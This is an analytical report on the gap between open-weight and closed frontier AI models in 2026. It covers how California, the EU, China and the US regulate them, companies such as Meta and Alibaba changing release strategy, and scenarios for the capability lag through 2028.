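California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a short report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

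Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

The law doesn't define when a model is too dangerous to release. A developer can publish a risky model's weights if it has been honest about the risk and has followed its own framework. Supporters see this as a strength because lawmakers don't have to choose safety tests that may be out of date within months. A $1 million fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, so the law probably works more through embarrassment and lawsuits than through the fine.

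The revenue threshold matters more to open developers than the lack of an exemption. Most of the Chinese start-ups earned too little in 2025 to count as large developers. Z.ai could pass the $500 million threshold for 2026 if its sales continue at their August pace, but California would have difficulty enforcing its law against a company in Beijing.

### China

China's main rules date from August 2023 and cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Under official guidance from 2024, companies should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and invasion of privacy.

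These rules apply to services, so a lab that only posts weights for download largely falls outside them. Most large developers also run a chatbot or sell access in China, and must register to do so. No published rule treats a frontier model differently because its weights are open. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found in July that officials had discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, but had decided nothing.

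The Chinese government could stop open releases, so Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably risky. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and foreign customers, and the government already watches the Chinese internet closely enough to trace most people who would use a model against it. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the US has the computers but also has better models of its own. This reasoning is about threats to the Chinese state, so it is much less reassuring for a hospital in another country.

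Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control at a roundtable held by China's top court in May. Developers could release basic models after registering them, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would normally have to keep the most sensitive models closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, this ban would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

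In July, Uren expected the run of very capable open releases to end soon because both governments had reasons to stop it. But the releases continued through the autumn.

If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from releasing the weights of their best models, it would lengthen the lag between open and closed models more than anything Washington has tried, because the best American open-weight model is about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

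### Do the rules reward the safer choice?

| Rule | What it covers | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | The strongest American models, on a voluntary basis | Reportedly exempt |
| US export controls of June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Less paperwork, but no exemption for systemic-risk models |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Same duties as closed models |
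| China's 2023 rules | Public AI services in mainland China | No separate rule for publishing weights |

The American framework puts the burden in the wrong place. A closed developer with a four-month lead over open models gives up about a quarter of it by waiting the full 30 days for a government review. An American rival that published the weights of an equally capable model wouldn't have to wait, though nobody could withdraw that model if it proved dangerous.

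The exemption is unlikely to lead OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their best models, because they would lose far more money by giving the models away than by waiting a month. It matters more for companies like Meta and Amazon, which have other income and already publish some of their models. If one of them were undecided, the exemption could lead it to publish a model, which can't be undone.

The best defence of the exemption is that reviewing American open models would achieve little at the moment. Attackers can already download stronger Chinese ones, so delaying Amazon's Ergo by a month would hold back an American competitor without keeping much capability from attackers. But this argument depends on Chinese developers staying ahead and continuing to publish their models. If they stopped publishing, or an American company overtook them, an American release would add much more risk.

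A single ability threshold for both tracks would avoid that problem. Reviewers would test an open model in its most dangerous modified form, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and few American open models would reach the threshold today. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and proposes requiring safety tests before any model can be sold in the US, including Chinese open-weight ones. That could influence Moonshot, which wants American hosts to pay it royalties, but not a developer that releases its weights for free.

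Governments can at least give defenders some warning about foreign releases. British and American testers did this for Kimi K3 four days before anyone could download the weights. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that CAISI could regularly test models, including Chinese ones, for $60 million a year.

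## Are the two tracks converging or diverging?

How long rules that treat open and closed models differently remain suitable will depend on how far apart the two tracks stay. Open models have trailed closed ones in ability by a fairly steady few months since 2025. Release procedures have become a little more alike, because some open developers now wait and test before they publish, but safeguards have grown further apart. More companies now work on both tracks, usually by selling access to their best model and publishing a weaker one.

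### Ability, procedure and safeguards

Open models did most of their catching up before 2026. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in 2024 Epoch AI put them 5 to 22 months behind closed models, depending on the task. Epoch AI's later averages of three and four months are too close together to show a trend, and on Raschka's index the lag at release has risen and fallen since 2024 with no clear direction. Hacking is a partial exception, because AISI's estimates of the lag were lower in 2026 than in 2025.

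Release procedures have converged slightly. Open developers now often launch a hosted version first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot and Z.ai did in the summer. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 10 August and published them 66 days later, after extra safety training. These gaps give outsiders a chance to test a model before its weights are published, which cannot be undone. But open developers often wait for reasons other than safety. Mistral, for example, spent three weeks training Large 4 further. Z.ai did deliberately delay a release for safety, but its two-week delay was much shorter than the two months Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public.

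Safeguards are diverging because closed developers keep adding protections around their models, as OpenAI did with Astra, and open developers mostly can't. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra training meant to make the model resist misuse without added filters (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*), but it still recommends that businesses add their own.

Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point. If so, developers have little excuse for skipping it. But a determined user can still undo it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could narrow the difference between open and closed models, if it works on large ones.

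### Companies that changed track

| Company | Strongest model in late 2026 | Open-weight models | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, closed | gpt-oss | Returned to open weights in August 2025 with a weaker model |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, closed | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Closed its best models from April 2026, then published weaker ones |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, closed | Qwen3.8-Flash and others | Closed its flagship in November 2026 |
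| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, closed | Gemma | None, as it already did both |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None |

OpenAI's return to open weights has been limited so far. It published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. But Lambert's October 2026 timeline of important open-weight models includes nothing newer from OpenAI.

Meta has changed course more often. It built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, then in April 2026 launched Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the launch that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

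On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. It also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. Meta kept that promise on 15 October, when it released the model under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model.

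When Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it already had better models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Lambert puts Muse Wonder about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on traditional benchmarks, and Muse Spark Open behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

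Meta's reasons for opening and closing models don't fit together well. In an August essay, Zuckerberg warned that if a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). If concentrated power is the main danger, the strongest model is the most important one to share. But two months later Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that the company usually keeps its strongest models closed for safety and capability reasons, and that it plans to keep publishing good ones (Yicai, 2026, *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源*).

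Wang may well be right about safety, but the timing also fits a commercial explanation. Meta promised open weights while it was struggling to keep up with its rivals, and it held back the model that brought it close to them.

Alibaba made a similar move within about three months. On 3 August it released Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, and said it would publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). Later that month it published the weights of a smaller model, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026). But in November it released Qwen4-Max with closed weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

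Income is a likely motive for keeping the weights private. In August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described Alibaba's plan to take a share of what large commercial users earned from the next open-weight Qwen. Keeping the weights private is a surer way to get paid than relying on a licence. However, Alibaba didn't raise prices. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for Qwen3.8-Max outside China, and both models have 2.4 trillion weights. Alibaba may care more about bringing customers to its cloud service than about the margin on each request.

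Alibaba also had a stronger product to protect. The company said Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This fits the game-theoretic prediction that trailing companies publish their models and leading ones don't. It is one case, though, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks earlier. If Alibaba's results hold up, the gap between open and closed models is no longer a good measure of the gap between China and the US, because one of China's best models is closed.

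Some licences have become more permissive and others more restrictive. Google used to reserve the right to restrict use of its Gemma models remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Stronger open models tend to have more conditions. Moonshot and Meta, for example, require some large businesses to sign separate agreements. Companies seem happy to give away small models, but try to keep some control over models that could earn a lot of money.

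### What pushes the tracks apart

Training costs make the best models harder to give away. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre that uses roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. By comparison, Z.ai spent about $300 million on all its research in the first half of 2026.

The extra spending may improve models in ways that popular benchmarks miss. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the full version of the model with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that Meta had focused on in the last stage of training and tasks it hadn't. The larger model did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its scores on the familiar ones would predict. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, which it says helps later training carry over to new problems. If that is generally true, an open developer with less money could match a closed model on commonly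 reported tests and still fall behind on unusual work. That would also help explain why open models do worse on private benchmarks.

Closed developers also have models they haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5. The wait may have shortened, but models now improve much more in 114 days. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon doubles about once in that period. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, and if Fable 5.1 also spent 114 days inside Anthropic, Moonshot was about six months behind Anthropic.

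A stronger internal model can help its developer build the next one, which probably explains much of the recent speed-up METR found at Anthropic. Open developers also use AI in their research, but they have to rely on their own weaker models or on closed ones, and some closed models, like Fable 5, block this kind of work. A small lead could therefore grow, though open developers will get more help from their own models as those improve.

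Better defences against distillation would slow any developer that depends on copying. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help with this. Zuckerberg disagrees, and told American officials to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." Yet Meta may limit distillation of its own model. The licence for Muse Spark Open also applies to the model's outputs, and Lambert says this makes it legally unclear whether developers can safely use them as training data.

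Finally, publishing a model is harder to justify when it has dangerous abilities. When open models could barely write an exploit, a developer risked little by publishing one without much testing. A company with other businesses to protect now has to consider how criminals might use its model, and Wang's mention of safety suggests that Meta does. Start-ups have less at risk, so as models become more dangerous, large companies may move towards closed release sooner than Moonshot or Z.ai.

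### What pulls them together

As costs fall, more developers and users can afford any given level of ability. Mozilla found that the price of using the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold over 45 months, halving about every seven and a half months. By August 2026, a single server could run an open model that scored ten points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, and a single graphics chip could run one 23 points below.

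Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily shorten the lag, because closed developers benefit from it too, but it makes the lag less important for many users. A company that needs software to sort invoices won't need the most capable model once an open one can do the job. Open and closed models are converging most clearly on everyday tasks like this, even if the best closed model stays months ahead.

Methods also spread. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from larger training runs, then from step-by-step reasoning, and then from agents that carry out long tasks. A closed lab starts each era with a lead, and others work out what it did and copy it. On their combined score of 0 to 100, the best open model was 35.8 points behind at the start of the first era but only 12.1 behind at the start of the second, thanks to DeepSeek's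 R1.

Governments help some open developers keep going. China supports open release directly, and American companies increasingly treat open models as a national interest. Wang told reporters that the centre of open development should stay in the US, according to Kitson. Lambert estimates that in October, Meta's release and a first model from the American start-up Reflection together roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Before that, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than any open Western model.

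These American releases didn't advance the open frontier, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were already stronger. But the releases make open development less dependent on China. If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing their best models, several open developers elsewhere would still be close to the frontier.

Staged release could also keep the open track going as models become more dangerous, because a developer that gives defenders access first has a stronger case against a ban on publication. But it also delays publication, so as open developers copy the careful procedures of closed ones, their models will tend to fall further behind.

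### Why straight-line forecasts fail

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, tested a chart that people were sharing online. It showed that open models' lag behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the line of best fit and found that it reached zero on that date.

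Dborin doubted the forecast. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other tests the lag had grown moderately. The headline index reflected the progress in coding, which made open models appear to be catching up in general.

When the day came, Raschka found that the lag was still about three months on a related index from the same company.

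A straight line fits the lag badly, partly because the lag grows between strong open releases and drops at each one, so the forecast depends heavily on where the line starts and ends. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. A line through those two points falls by 31 days over 100 days and reaches zero in late May 2027. But a line from 4 November to 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days, rises to 458 days by December 2027. Both lines use the 4 November figure, and neither gives a useful forecast.

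Forecasts also go wrong because the lag is the difference between two fast-moving trends, and a small error in either changes the answer completely. Mozilla estimated that the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which were then 0.8 doublings ahead. If both rates held:

months until open models catch up = 0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11

Open models would then catch up around August 2027. But with METR's newer figure of 3.6 months for closed models and Mozilla's figure for open ones, open models would slowly fall further behind. The two estimates use different sets of tasks, so neither projection is reliable.

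The lag also depends on company decisions that can't be predicted from a trend line. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed removed a strong candidate from the open track in a single day. The lag would reach zero only if a company with the best model in the world released it openly.

In a more careful analysis, Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open developers take to match the first closed model of each era, and find that this time has roughly halved with each era. Matching took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, and in the present era Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. If the pattern continues, it would take about two and a half months in the next era.

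Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out in the same period as Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the tests used. An open model that catches the first closed model of an era may also still trail the leader, because closed labs keep releasing new ones. In this era they have released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the last.

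Open developers' lag behind closed ones fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 months in the present era. Measured in closed releases, however, it rose from about 2.2 to 2.9. More frequent releases are probably smaller steps, so this rise doesn't show that open developers are slowing down. But much of the drop in months may come from the whole field moving faster, rather than from open developers gaining on closed ones.

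### Three courses to 2028

If the lag stays between about three and six months, closed labs will keep building new systems and perhaps holding them back, and anyone will be able to download something similar within half a year, as happened in 2026. This has been the pattern since 2025, so it is the best guess for 2027. For it to last through 2028, open developers would have to keep finding enough money and chips to match the closed labs' pace.

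They don't need to fall much short of that pace for the lag to widen. If both tracks move at steady speeds:

later lag = present lag + months passed × (1 − open speed ÷ closed speed)

| Open developers' speed, compared with closed ones | Lag after two years, starting from four months |
|---|---|
| 110% | 1.6 months |
| 100% | 4 months |
| 90% | 6.4 months |
| 75% | 10 months |
| 50% | 16 months |

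After 2027, open models look more likely to fall further behind closed ones than to narrow the gap. AI-assisted research and rising training costs both favour the companies with the best models and the most chips, and an open developer that catches up may stop releasing its weights. But this is a weak prediction, because open developers have so far recovered each time closed developers pulled ahead.

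The third course is for open developers to keep publishing models, but only those below an agreed level of danger. They might freely release models for coding, medicine and office work, and withhold any that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The agreed level could rise as defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* recommends something like this, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. Meta already says that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", so in principle a model could fail to meet them.

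This course is the least likely to happen by itself, because a single capable developer that ignores the threshold can undo it. It would probably require a rule from the Chinese government as well as promises from American companies.

| Course | Signs that it is under way |
|---|---|
| Steady lag | New open leaders come out two to six months behind, with no trend over a full year. New skills in closed models reach open ones within about six months. |
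| Widening lag | Several open leaders in a row come out further behind than the one before, on private tests as well as public ones. |
| Open release stops below a danger threshold | Developers withhold weights because a model failed published tests. The lag grows for hacking and biology but not for ordinary work. |

A longer lag could mean that open developers can't keep up, or that they have stopped publishing their best work. Comparing Chinese companies' hosted models with their downloadable ones can help tell which. If closed models like Qwen4-Max stay close to the American frontier while the best downloadable model falls behind, the companies can still keep up but are choosing not to release their best models. If their hosted models fall behind too, the likelier causes are a lack of chips and money, or better defences against copying.
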